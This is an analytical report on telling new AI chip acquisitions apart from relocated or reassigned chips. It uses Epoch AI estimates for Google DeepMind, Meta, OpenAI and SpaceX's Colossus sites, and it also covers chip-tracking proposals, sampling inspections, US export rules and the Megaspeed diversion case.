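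Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s went into existing buildings, so someone looking only for new buildings would have missed it. Meta moved other racks out of those buildings, but it is unclear whether any of them held AI chips, so this may not be a case of relocated AI servers.

Compute could grow faster than power as owners adopt newer chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's IT power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 MW, while its computing capacity will rise about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e.

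### The donor-site test

If an owner fills a new building with chips from its other sites, those sites must lose chips. An observer can therefore check whether power use, cooling activity or the number of chips fell at another of the owner's sites around the time the new building filled up. The fall should normally come first, because servers can't run while they are being moved.

The comparison should use the power draw, in megawatts, of the chips that could have moved. In the earlier invented example, Site A lost 50,000 of its 100,000 H100s. This would cut its chips' full-load IT power from about 145 MW to 73 MW, which should be noticeable to anyone with meter readings. Moving 10,000 H100s would cut it by only about 15 MW, which normal changes in use could easily hide.

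| What happens at the owner's other sites | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- |
| A matching fall just before the new site fills | Relocation, or retirement of old chips while the owner buys new ones |
| A much smaller fall | Mostly new or stored chips, perhaps with some that moved |
| A fall, then a recovery | New chips replaced chips that moved or retired, or the site had an outage |
| No fall at any site, with good data on all of them | New chips, or chips from storage |
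| No fall at the sites that observers can see | Unresolved, because other sites may have lost chips |

A matching fall in Site A's power use doesn't prove relocation, because scrapping the H100s would cause the same fall. The absence of a fall can be more informative. It makes a large relocation unlikely, provided the observer has checked every site and the owner hasn't refilled the old halls.

An observer with images only from January and June could also miss a hall that emptied in February and refilled in May. Cooling activity depends on the weather, so it is safest to compare readings taken in similar weather.

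The hardest requirement is knowing all the owner's sites. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. At 1,453 watts per chip, 10 MW supports about 6,900 H100s. An owner could therefore move 50,000 H100s out of eight sites too small for satellites to find reliably, and no known site would show a fall.

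### What chip generation rules out

The test is easier when the observer knows which type of chip is in the new building, because reallocated chips can only have come from a site that had the same type.

Rack design makes it harder to pass off old chips as new ones. The common GB200 system is a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws about 132 kilowatts. A standard H100 server is air-cooled, holds eight GPUs and draws about 10 kilowatts. These older servers don't fit in the slots of a GB200 rack. If an observer confirms that a site contains 1,000 GB200 racks, those racks hold up to 72,000 GPUs of that generation and no relocated H100s.

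This applies to the rack, not necessarily to the whole hall. An owner might put air-cooled servers in a hall with liquid cooling if the hall also has enough cold air. Large chillers outside don't show which kind of server is inside, because they can remove heat from either. To find out, an observer needs a photograph of the racks, a delivery record or a credible company statement.

Chip generation also becomes weaker evidence of new compute as the generation ages. When Oracle opened the first building at Abilene in 2025, few earlier sites had GB200s that could have been moved there. By the end of that year, Abilene's first two buildings alone held about 100,000 GB200s. If Oracle now filled another site with GB200s, an observer would have to check whether some had come from Abilene.

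## Sharing one owner's chips among teams and tenants

An owner can reassign chips to different users without leaving any trace outside the building. A rack that trained a language model last month may rank advertisements this month while drawing the same power. A laboratory inside a larger company can therefore gain compute without its parent buying chips or opening a new site.

### The allocation formula

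For a laboratory that runs on its parent's chips:

compute used = stock owned × share in operation × share allocated to the laboratory

The stock rises when the parent buys chips, the share in operation rises when it installs stored chips, and the allocated share rises when it gives the laboratory a bigger part of the running fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and that 46% of this capacity served Google DeepMind. Raising that share by ten percentage points would have given DeepMind about 342,000 extra H100e, more than all of Colossus 1, without Google buying any chips.

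The three terms multiply, so proportional changes in them multiply too. If the stock doubles and the allocated share rises from 40% to 60%, the laboratory's compute triples (2 × 1.5 = 3).

### DeepMind's growth in 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind at 1.58 million H100e in December 2025, second only to OpenAI. The figure covers research, training and inference (running finished models for users), so it includes the chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models in Google's products. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024.

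| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's stock | 1.36 million H100e | 4.98 million H100e | × 3.66 |
| Share in operation | 71% | 69% | × 0.97 |
| Share allocated to DeepMind | 44% | 46% | × 1.05 |
| DeepMind's compute | 420,000 H100e | 1.58 million H100e | × 3.8 |

(The first three changes multiply to 3.7 rather than 3.8 because every figure is a rounded median.)

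On these numbers, nearly all the growth came from new stock. If DeepMind's share had stayed at 44%, it would have ended 2025 with about 1.51 million H100e. The increase in its share added only about 70,000 of the 1.16 million H100e it gained.

Google's spending makes the growth in its stock of chips plausible. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi put capex for 2025 at $91.4 billion. The "vast majority" went to technical infrastructure, and about 60% of that paid for servers. Google therefore spent up to $55 billion on servers, or about $15,000 for each of the 3.62 million H100e it seems to have added. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a GB200 costs $13,000–17,000 per H100e. TPUs should cost Google less, though the $55 billion also paid for ordinary servers.

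The nearly constant share is much weaker evidence. Google never said how it divided its compute in 2024, so Epoch AI took its model's 2025 range of 32–67%, widened it to 25–75% and applied that to 2024, an estimate it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". The share hardly changes in the table partly because Epoch AI assumed it was similar in both years. Epoch AI also calculated the share in operation from an assumed deployment lag, which was the same for both years.

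It is easy to see how much the 2024 guess matters. Google had about 960,000 H100e running at the end of that year, so each possible share implies a different starting point for DeepMind:

| DeepMind's share at the end of 2024 | Its compute then | Growth to 1.58 million H100e | Part due to the change in share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 240,000 H100e | × 6.6 | × 1.84 |
| 30% | 288,000 H100e | × 5.5 | × 1.53 |
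| 44% | 422,000 H100e | × 3.7 | × 1.05 |
| 75% | 720,000 H100e | × 2.2 | × 0.61 |

The 30% is Dean's April 2025 estimate of how much of its AI fleet Google was using to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It may leave out some of the Gemini inference that Epoch AI counts. Dean also estimated a bigger Google fleet than Epoch AI did, at 21% of a world total of 8.5 million H100e. By Dean's figures, the laboratory had about 535,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate despite the lower share.

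Google's running fleet grew 3.6-fold in 2025, more than DeepMind's share of it grew in any row. Even if that share had risen from 25% to 67%, the extremes of the two ranges, it would have grown only 2.7-fold. The conclusion that most of the growth came from new stock is therefore fairly well supported. But the evidence doesn't show that reallocation contributed almost nothing, because nobody outside Google knows the 2024 share.

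### Where the 46% comes from

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names DeepMind and Meta's laboratory as the developers whose compute is hardest to estimate. For DeepMind in 2025, the main clue is Ashkenazi's statement that about half of Google's machine-learning compute would serve Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other organisations. In February 2026 she said she expected Cloud to get "just over half" that year.

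DeepMind isn't confined to the other half, because Cloud also sells businesses access to Gemini. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part of each half and adds them:

DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

Of these figures, only the 50% comes from Google. The 35% is DeepMind's share of Cloud, which was running about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI reasons that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and that Anthropic's inference used under a million H100e, so Gemini's share of Cloud was probably below half. The 57% is DeepMind's share of everything else, including Search, YouTube, advertising and research.

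Even the 50% is ambiguous, because Ashkenazi didn't say whether she was measuring chips, power or money. She also gave the figure for 2026 while answering a question about capex, so she may have meant new machines rather than the whole fleet. The difference between new machines and the whole fleet matters little for 2025, because chips added that year made up about 73% of Google's stock. If Cloud received half of those and anywhere from 25% to 75% of the older ones, its overall share was 43–57%.

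Alphabet's spending on shared AI research provides some evidence for the 57%. The company includes this spending in an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which totaled $16.8 billion in 2025. It says the expense is mainly for this research, though it also covers some legal, staff and charitable costs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including roughly $8 billion on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e of its chips for this research and development.

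DeepMind's compute is probably cheaper, since it mostly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no cloud company a profit. Epoch AI thinks the cost is below $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went on compute at $1, it would have paid for about 960,000 H100e for research alone. Epoch AI suspects that estimates of this kind are too high. If this one is right, though, the 57% is too low, because 57% of the non-Cloud half is about 970,000 H100e, which also has to run the Gemini chatbot and the AI answers in Search.

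The same expense, which covers shared AI research, rose 60% from $10.5 billion in 2024, while depreciation on all of Alphabet's property rose 38%. This hints that DeepMind's share of the fleet went up, but the evidence is weak because Alphabet was also paying more for AI researchers.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because if Cloud had half and training had 40%, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, Search, YouTube and advertising. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta uses a lot of its AI compute to choose advertisements and posts.

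### A bigger share without moving old chips

Even if DeepMind's share rose sharply, Google needn't have taken any chips from other teams. If DeepMind had 25% of the running fleet at the end of 2024, or 240,000 H100e, it would have needed another 1.34 million to reach its 2025 level. Google's running fleet grew by 2.46 million H100e in 2025, so Google could have met that need by giving DeepMind 54% of the additional chips.

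A constant share can also hide reassignment. If DeepMind receives 100,000 H100e of new TPUs and passes the same amount of older hardware to Cloud, its share stays the same. Cloud's customers then have 100,000 H100e more than before, all of it older hardware.

An observer can be sure from these totals that chips were reassigned only if a laboratory gains more compute than its parent's whole running fleet does and isn't renting chips from elsewhere. DeepMind's gain of 1.16 million H100e was less than half of the growth in Google's fleet, so an observer can't tell from the totals whether any of it came from reassignment.

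Google moves capacity between teams. At an investor conference in March 2026, Anat Ashkenazi said the company mostly uses TPUs internally and spoke of "moving that capacity to where it's needed" (Alphabet, *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript 03 03 26*, 2026). She also said Google checks demand frequently to see whether it should "start reallocating", but she didn't say how much capacity it had moved, or to whom.

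Google described its priorities for compute more clearly on its July 2026 earnings call. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the call, reports that developing the most advanced models comes first, followed by Search, YouTube and Cloud. This order doesn't necessarily give DeepMind a bigger share, because Cloud needed more compute too. Its revenue had grown 82% in a year, according to Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026*, and Google had been short of capacity for its customers for several quarters.

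Google has also started using other companies' data centres, including SpaceX's, to serve large customers. If rented chips take over some of Cloud's work, Google can give its own TPUs to DeepMind. DeepMind's compute then rises even though Google owns no more chips and Cloud's customers lose nothing, a case the formula does not account for.

Purchases will probably still account for most of DeepMind's compute growth in 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet has raised its planned capex for the year to $195–205 billion, more than double what it spent in 2025.

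### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's main AI laboratory is Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which the company called Meta AI before 2025. Epoch AI applies the same formula to it, with an extra term for compute that Meta rents:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's stock | 829,000 H100e | 2.31 million H100e | × 2.8 |
| Share in operation | 68% | 74% | × 1.09 |
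| Share allocated to MSL | 45% | 52% | × 1.16 |
| Rented compute | None in the model | 91,000 H100e | × 1.1 on the total |
| MSL's compute | 248,000 H100e | 996,000 H100e | × 4.0 |

New stock is again the largest factor, but the smaller factors together multiply MSL's compute by about 1.4. The rented part is especially uncertain. Meta had signed several cloud contracts by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of that capacity was running yet.

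The rest of Meta's AI chips mostly run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Early in 2025 Meta told investors that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business", including recommenders, rather than to generative AI. MSL could still have received most of the AI spending, because the core business also includes non-AI spending. For example, if 70% of capex was for AI and 51% was for the core business, the core business could have included the 30% that was not for AI, leaving only 21% for recommenders. MSL could then have received the other 49% of capex, which is 70% of the AI spending.

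The best evidence of the laboratory's share of Meta's chips in 2024 is Meta's cluster of at least 100,000 H100s for training Llama 4. That cluster was about 18% of the roughly 562,000 H100e Meta had running. Epoch AI thinks a share above 20% is very likely and uses a range of 25–80%. Even the 18% figure holds only if the laboratory had the cluster to itself. The largest Llama 4 training run that Meta disclosed used 32,000 H100s, and nobody outside Meta knows whether recommenders ever ran on the rest of the cluster.

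SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to MSL. Meta's running fleet grew by 1.16 million H100e that year. Half of that is 580,000, and adding the 248,000 from 2024 gives 828,000, or 48% of the fleet. This is close to the 52% that Epoch AI uses, but the two aren't independent, because Epoch AI consulted the SemiAnalysis figure when it chose its range of 33–80%. Other analysts, in passing remarks on a podcast, put recommenders at 50–60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025. Around then, Meta began hiring heavily for MSL and promised it more compute, so the split may have shifted by December.

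### The ceiling on reallocation

Reallocation can give a laboratory at most all of its parent's running chips. If the laboratory already uses a share *s* of them, taking over the rest multiplies its compute by 1/*s*, so a laboratory with half of the chips can at most double its compute.

With a 46% share, DeepMind could have grown at most 2.2-fold through reallocation. The limit would be 3.1-fold if its share was 32% and 1.5-fold if it was 67%. At the 2025 pace of growth, DeepMind would reach the 2.2-fold limit in about seven months.

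The practical limit is lower, because Google has promised capacity to its customers. By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 1.1 million of Google's running H100e served Cloud work unrelated to DeepMind. If Google kept those chips on Cloud work and gave DeepMind all the others, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100e, only 47% more than it had. Google would then have no AI chips left for advertising or YouTube recommendations.

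Installing chips held in storage could have added almost as much. If Google had installed its whole stock and kept DeepMind's share at 46%, DeepMind would also have reached about 2.3 million H100e. If Google had installed the whole stock and given DeepMind every chip in the company, DeepMind's compute would have roughly tripled. Any further growth would have required buying or renting more chips.

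The ceiling also provides a test for claims of growth. If a laboratory's compute grows by a factor *g* from a starting share *s*, the fleet available to it must have grown by a factor of at least *g* × *s*. For example, if a laboratory starts with half of its parent's running chips and then quadruples its compute, that fleet must have at least doubled. Reallocation alone could only have doubled the laboratory's compute, so the parent must also have acquired chips, rented them or installed stored ones. The test works best when the growth figure comes from the laboratory's own disclosures. It would be circular with Epoch AI's figures for DeepMind, because Epoch AI calculated the laboratory's compute from the parent's stock.

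### OpenAI's power figures

For developers that rent, the "parent" is in effect a group of cloud companies. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years, though it gave the figures in gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's estimates from this power and from OpenAI's cloud spending are as follows (90% intervals in brackets):

| End of | Disclosed power | H100e from power | H100e from cloud spending |
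| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | No estimate |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The power figures triple each year, but the early ones are too rounded to give a precise growth rate. If 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 GW anything from 0.55 to 0.65, then OpenAI's power grew between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to look for more exact numbers, but their heights matched the rounded labels.

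OpenAI also didn't specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI considers IT power about 90% likely. If OpenAI meant facility power, it would have had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

To convert power to compute, Epoch AI has to decide which chips OpenAI added each year. It assumes the mix matched Nvidia's sales at the time, after allowing for the deployment lag. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a chip that needs 1,500 watts and one that needs 1,000, Epoch AI would assign 60% of OpenAI's new power to the first and 40% to the second.

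This assumes that the added chips were recent models. OpenAI gained 1.3 GW in 2025. It would have ended the year with about 1.28 million H100e if cloud companies had supplied all of that power with H100s that had been running for other customers, or about 1.96 million if they had supplied only GB200s. The disclosed power would be 1.9 GW in either case. Because OpenAI didn't describe the hardware, the apparent growth in its compute could be anywhere from 3.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

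The spending model doesn't depend on this assumption, and its 2025 estimate is within 6% of the power-based one, which gives some support to Epoch AI's choice of chip mix. But the spending model's interval includes both the H100 case and the GB200 case, so it can't rule out older hardware.

For 2024, when the two models' estimates are further apart, Dean's estimate of 460,000 H100e falls between them. It doesn't settle which model is more accurate, because Dean also started from reports of OpenAI's costs.

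OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, and SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical, so OpenAI probably kept the chips it already had as its fleet grew. We can't tell from the contracts whether someone else had used the additional chips first. Vendors certainly sold enough new chips to supply the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, which implies sales of roughly 13 million that year. OpenAI gained about 1.36 million, around a tenth of that. Nvidia's statement that an AI developer's cloud purchases contributed meaningfully to its revenue also suggests that much of the growth came from new chips.

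### What counts as a renter's compute

Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own chips. Epoch AI thinks this capacity is probably missing from OpenAI's power figures and could be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell its Claude models, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total, of which they make up roughly 10%. If OpenAI began counting in the same way, its reported compute could rise by up to 435,000 H100e with no change in how any chip is used.

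A developer's total compute can also grow at a different rate from its research compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, but research had a larger share in 2024. If research had two-thirds in 2024, its compute would have grown 3.4-fold in 2025, while the total grew 4.5-fold. A research team with half of OpenAI's compute could at most double its compute by taking chips from inference, which would leave none to run ChatGPT.

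For Anthropic, individual sites are better evidence of new hardware than totals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute rose by about 980,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, to 1.19 million, but it derived the starting figure from spending and the final one from power. Amazon's Indiana campus accounts for nearly half of that gain, and its chips were probably new, unlike those Anthropic later leased at Colossus 1.

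## Records of individual chips

Sales figures, company accounts, power readings and cluster lists all give totals, and a total can stay the same while the chips it counts change. A serial number identifies one chip. If an inspector records a serial number at one site in March and finds it at another site in September, the chip has moved. If a serial number has never appeared in the owner's records, the chip is probably new to that owner.

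Journalists have traced at least one rack this way. In November 2026 a Chinese lender's filings listed a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre, with its serial number, as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports. Gigabyte then said the number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with an export permit, according to UDN's *彭博追查GB300流入中國大陸 技嘉：相關流程完整且合法合規*. The two records place the rack with a Malaysian customer and later in Shanghai, but don't show who moved it.

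The serial number identifies only the rack, so somebody could replace any of its 72 GPUs without changing the number. The number also comes from loan paperwork rather than a physical inspection. Another company listed 32 H200 servers at the same site without serial numbers, which made them harder to trace.

Without serial numbers, investigators can still follow shipments through trade records, but less reliably. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight GPUs. Labels can also be wrong. One shipment to Shanghai in 2025 contained "storage chassis" at $264,108 apiece, which Bloomberg considered too expensive for storage equipment.

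### Shavit's chip directory

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking every advanced AI chip from the factory to its owner. The aim was to let governments check that nobody was training AI models in breach of agreed rules, but the same records would help to measure acquisitions. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. An international group of governments monitors the factories that make advanced chips, so that it knows how many they produce. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen such factories.
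2. Companies pass the unfinished chips along a recorded chain. If some go missing, the most recent holder is responsible.
3. When a chip reaches its final owner, a directory links the chip's unique ID to that owner.
4. The owner reports later changes, such as a resale or a damaged chip. Most owners would be data-centre operators, which Shavit thinks are well placed to do this.
5. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory and ask the owner to produce them. They check each serial number, read the chip's activity log and look for signs of tampering.

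The directory records each chip's owner, not its site. If a company bought 50,000 chips, it would gain 50,000 entries, but moving 50,000 chips between its own sites would leave its entries unchanged. Anyone who could read the directory could therefore tell purchases from relocations. To find out which chips had moved, they would also need a record of each chip's site, and even that record wouldn't show whether a chip had been reassigned.

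Shavit proposed that the inspectors and the companies involved should trust the directory, not that the public should be able to read it.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect missing chips without looking at all of them. If a fraction *m* of an owner's registered chips is missing and the inspectors ask for *s* chips at random, then:

chance of asking for at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*s*

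Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips in the directory but has secretly sold 1,000 of them. Checking 100 chips gives a 63% chance of discovering this, and checking 300 gives about 95%. The number of checks depends heavily on how many chips are missing:

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |

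The number of checks needed depends much less on fleet size than on the fraction of chips missing. For a fleet of a million chips with 1% missing, 300 checks would still be enough. But checks would not reveal chips that never entered the directory, because inspectors ask only for chips listed there. Shavit's scheme therefore starts at the factories.

Shavit's own formula is more complicated because it is designed to detect forbidden training runs. Checking a chip used in such a run can reveal the run only if the chip saved a record of its work. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a record every ten days on average, so about 95% of chips would have at least one after 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of detecting each run of about 10^25 operations would require 771 checks a year.

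Inspectors could check whether a new site contains old chips by reading a random sample of serial numbers there. Suppose they read 100 and find that the owner had none of those chips before the site was built. If 3% of the site's chips had come from the owner's older sites, the chance of missing them all would be only 4.8%. If 40 of the 100 chips were old, the inspectors could estimate that 30–50% of the site's chips had been moved there. They would need access to the building and a record of when the owner acquired each chip.

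### Cost, secrecy and older chips

Shavit estimated that a worldwide system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. With 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, catching runs of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year, and the estimate assumes that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. The assumed stock is about 30 million H100e, the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's estimate of all sales up to the end of 2025.

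Inspectors would need to make far more checks to catch smaller training runs. Catching runs the size of GPT-3's would take about 2.4 million checks a year, given a world stock of 10 million H100s.

Developers may also refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Shavit suggests they could remove the storage drives from a server and send the rest to a neutral inspection site. This would protect their data, but they could not use the server while it was away.

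Existing chips are harder to record. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Owners have since bought millions more. A directory started now would rely on owners to declare the chips they already had, so an undeclared old chip could later look like a new purchase.

### The American duty to report clusters

The United States briefly required companies to report large clusters, though not individual chips. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered companies that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s running 8-bit operations. Companies had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

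In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and extended them to clusters that companies planned to acquire or build within six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The information required by the proposed rule would not have shown whether a company had bought chips or moved them. If a company had moved 30,000 H100s from each of two sites into one building, it would have had to report a new cluster of 60,000 even though it had bought no chips. Neither old site would have been large enough to report, so officials would have had no earlier entries for comparison. They could have asked where the chips came from, because the rule allowed follow-up questions. The public would not have seen the answers, because the government planned to keep companies' reports confidential.

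### Transfers under export rules

American export rules distinguish exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country. A company that moves its own chips between two Malaysian sites, for the same user and purpose, therefore doesn't make an in-country transfer. If it sends them to Thailand, that is a re-export, even though the company still owns them. Moves within the United States fall into none of these categories.

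Licence applications name the parties, so officials could often tell a sale from a company's shipment to itself, but only for chips that need a licence. The controls that took effect on 19 November 2026 require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Google and Microsoft could therefore move chips into these countries without creating a licence record. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the public can't use them.

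The new rules also cover some changes of user. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The licence applications could reveal who uses chips that stay in their racks, which export records would not normally show.

Congress may extend the licensing system. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill that would require licences for the export, re-export or in-country transfer of certain chips. More licences would give officials more records of sales and transfers abroad, but still no records of chips moved between American sites.

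### Location verification

A second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to have a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as possible methods.

The time a chip takes to answer a signal, or "ping", would limit how far away it could be. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the ping and the reply together travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. Detours and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Pings could show that a chip isn't in China, but they usually couldn't distinguish two sites in the same region. A chip in storage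 wouldn't answer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account.

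Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the inspection option because the act's March 2026 version allows "periodic" inspections instead of requiring random ones. An owner who knows the inspection date in advance could bring missing chips back or hide ones that shouldn't be there. Rehman has no legal experience, but the objection also matters for the sampling calculation, which assumes that the owner can't prepare for the inspectors' choices.

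The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it and the licensing bill in the annual defence bill. The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the security measures.

Regular pings tied to a chip's ID could distinguish some purchases from relocations abroad. If a chip responded from Malaysia for a year and then from Thailand, it would have moved, while a chip responding for the first time might be new. But the bill is meant to detect illegal diversion, and the March version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Chip makers would report suspected diversion to the government, so outside researchers would presumably see very little of the data.

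### Megaspeed's missing chips

The allegation against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows that chip counts are hard to interpret without serial numbers. Bloomberg compared the company's imports with what Nvidia saw in Megaspeed's data centres, though people often describe the gap as one between chips ordered and chips found. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia saw tens of thousands fewer, according to Ben's Bites' summary of the report, *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*.

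Orders would have been a worse basis for the comparison. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of a later Reuters investigation, describes $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, nearly three times the value of those imports. The records include equipment orders, customers' advance payments and loans, so some machines may appear more than once, and suppliers may not have delivered others. The documents don't show that any hardware reached China.

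Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that checks by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no illicit transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Nvidia also said there was no evidence that the chips had gone to China, and more recently that it was cooperating with congressional investigations. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for its sales records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, citing the risk of diversion, and a criminal investigation is still open.

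A gap between imports and a physical count is a good reason to investigate, but the missing chips could be in storage, at a site that nobody visited, with a legal buyer or in China. An American official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. Officials worried that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no conclusive evidence that the company had sent chips to China.

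A chip count that matches a company's imports doesn't prove that the company still has the chips it imported. A company that imported 100,000 chips and sold 20,000 could borrow 20,000 of the same model before an inspection. The inspectors would count 100,000 and find nothing wrong unless they compared the serial numbers with shipping records.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. If the firm records every serial number and compares the list with what suppliers shipped, it could identify which chips are missing. Somebody would still have to find those serial numbers at another site to learn where the chips went.

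## Applying the evidence to one owner, SpaceX and its Colossus sites

SpaceX runs two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Nobody has published serial numbers for their chips, but the other evidence is unusually good. SpaceX has published accounts since it sold shares to the public in 2026, and it reports the combined power draw of all the AI chips it has installed. These figures, together with counts of each chip type, are enough to label most of the changes in its fleet since 2024.

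### The timeline

The developer xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, built both sites. It trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle and opened Colossus 1 in 2024. Most of the dates and chip counts below come from Epoch AI.

| Date | Event | Type of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 100,000 Hoppers running at Colossus 1 | Acquisition |
| By February 2025 | Another 100,000 Hoppers there | Acquisition |
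| March 2025 | xAI takes over X | Change of corporate owner |
| During 2025 | 30,000 Blackwells added at Colossus 1 | Acquisition |
| By October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s running at Colossus 2 | Acquisition of at least 80,000, probably all |
| February 2026 | SpaceX takes over xAI | Change of corporate owner |
| By April 2026 | Another 110,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 | Acquisition |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Reassignment, at least at Colossus 1 |
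| July 2026 | Reflection AI rents GB300s at Colossus 2 | Reassignment, or first use of new chips |
| October 2026 | Google rents 110,000 GPUs | Reassignment, or first use of new chips |

None of these events is known to be a relocation. The chip counts are more reliable than the dates, because Epoch AI takes the counts mostly from company statements but often has to estimate when a batch began working. It estimates that between 40% and 95% of the second 100,000 Hoppers were running at the end of 2024, so about 55,000 chips could have started in either 2024 or 2025.

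The first 100,000 Hoppers are fairly easy to label as mostly new because xAI had so little compute before them. Its AI capex was only $463 million in 2023, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its share-sale prospectus. At $27,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range, that would have bought about 17,000 H100s. So at least 83,000 of the first 100,000 Hoppers must have been new in 2024, unless the company leased some earlier or received them in 2023 and paid later.

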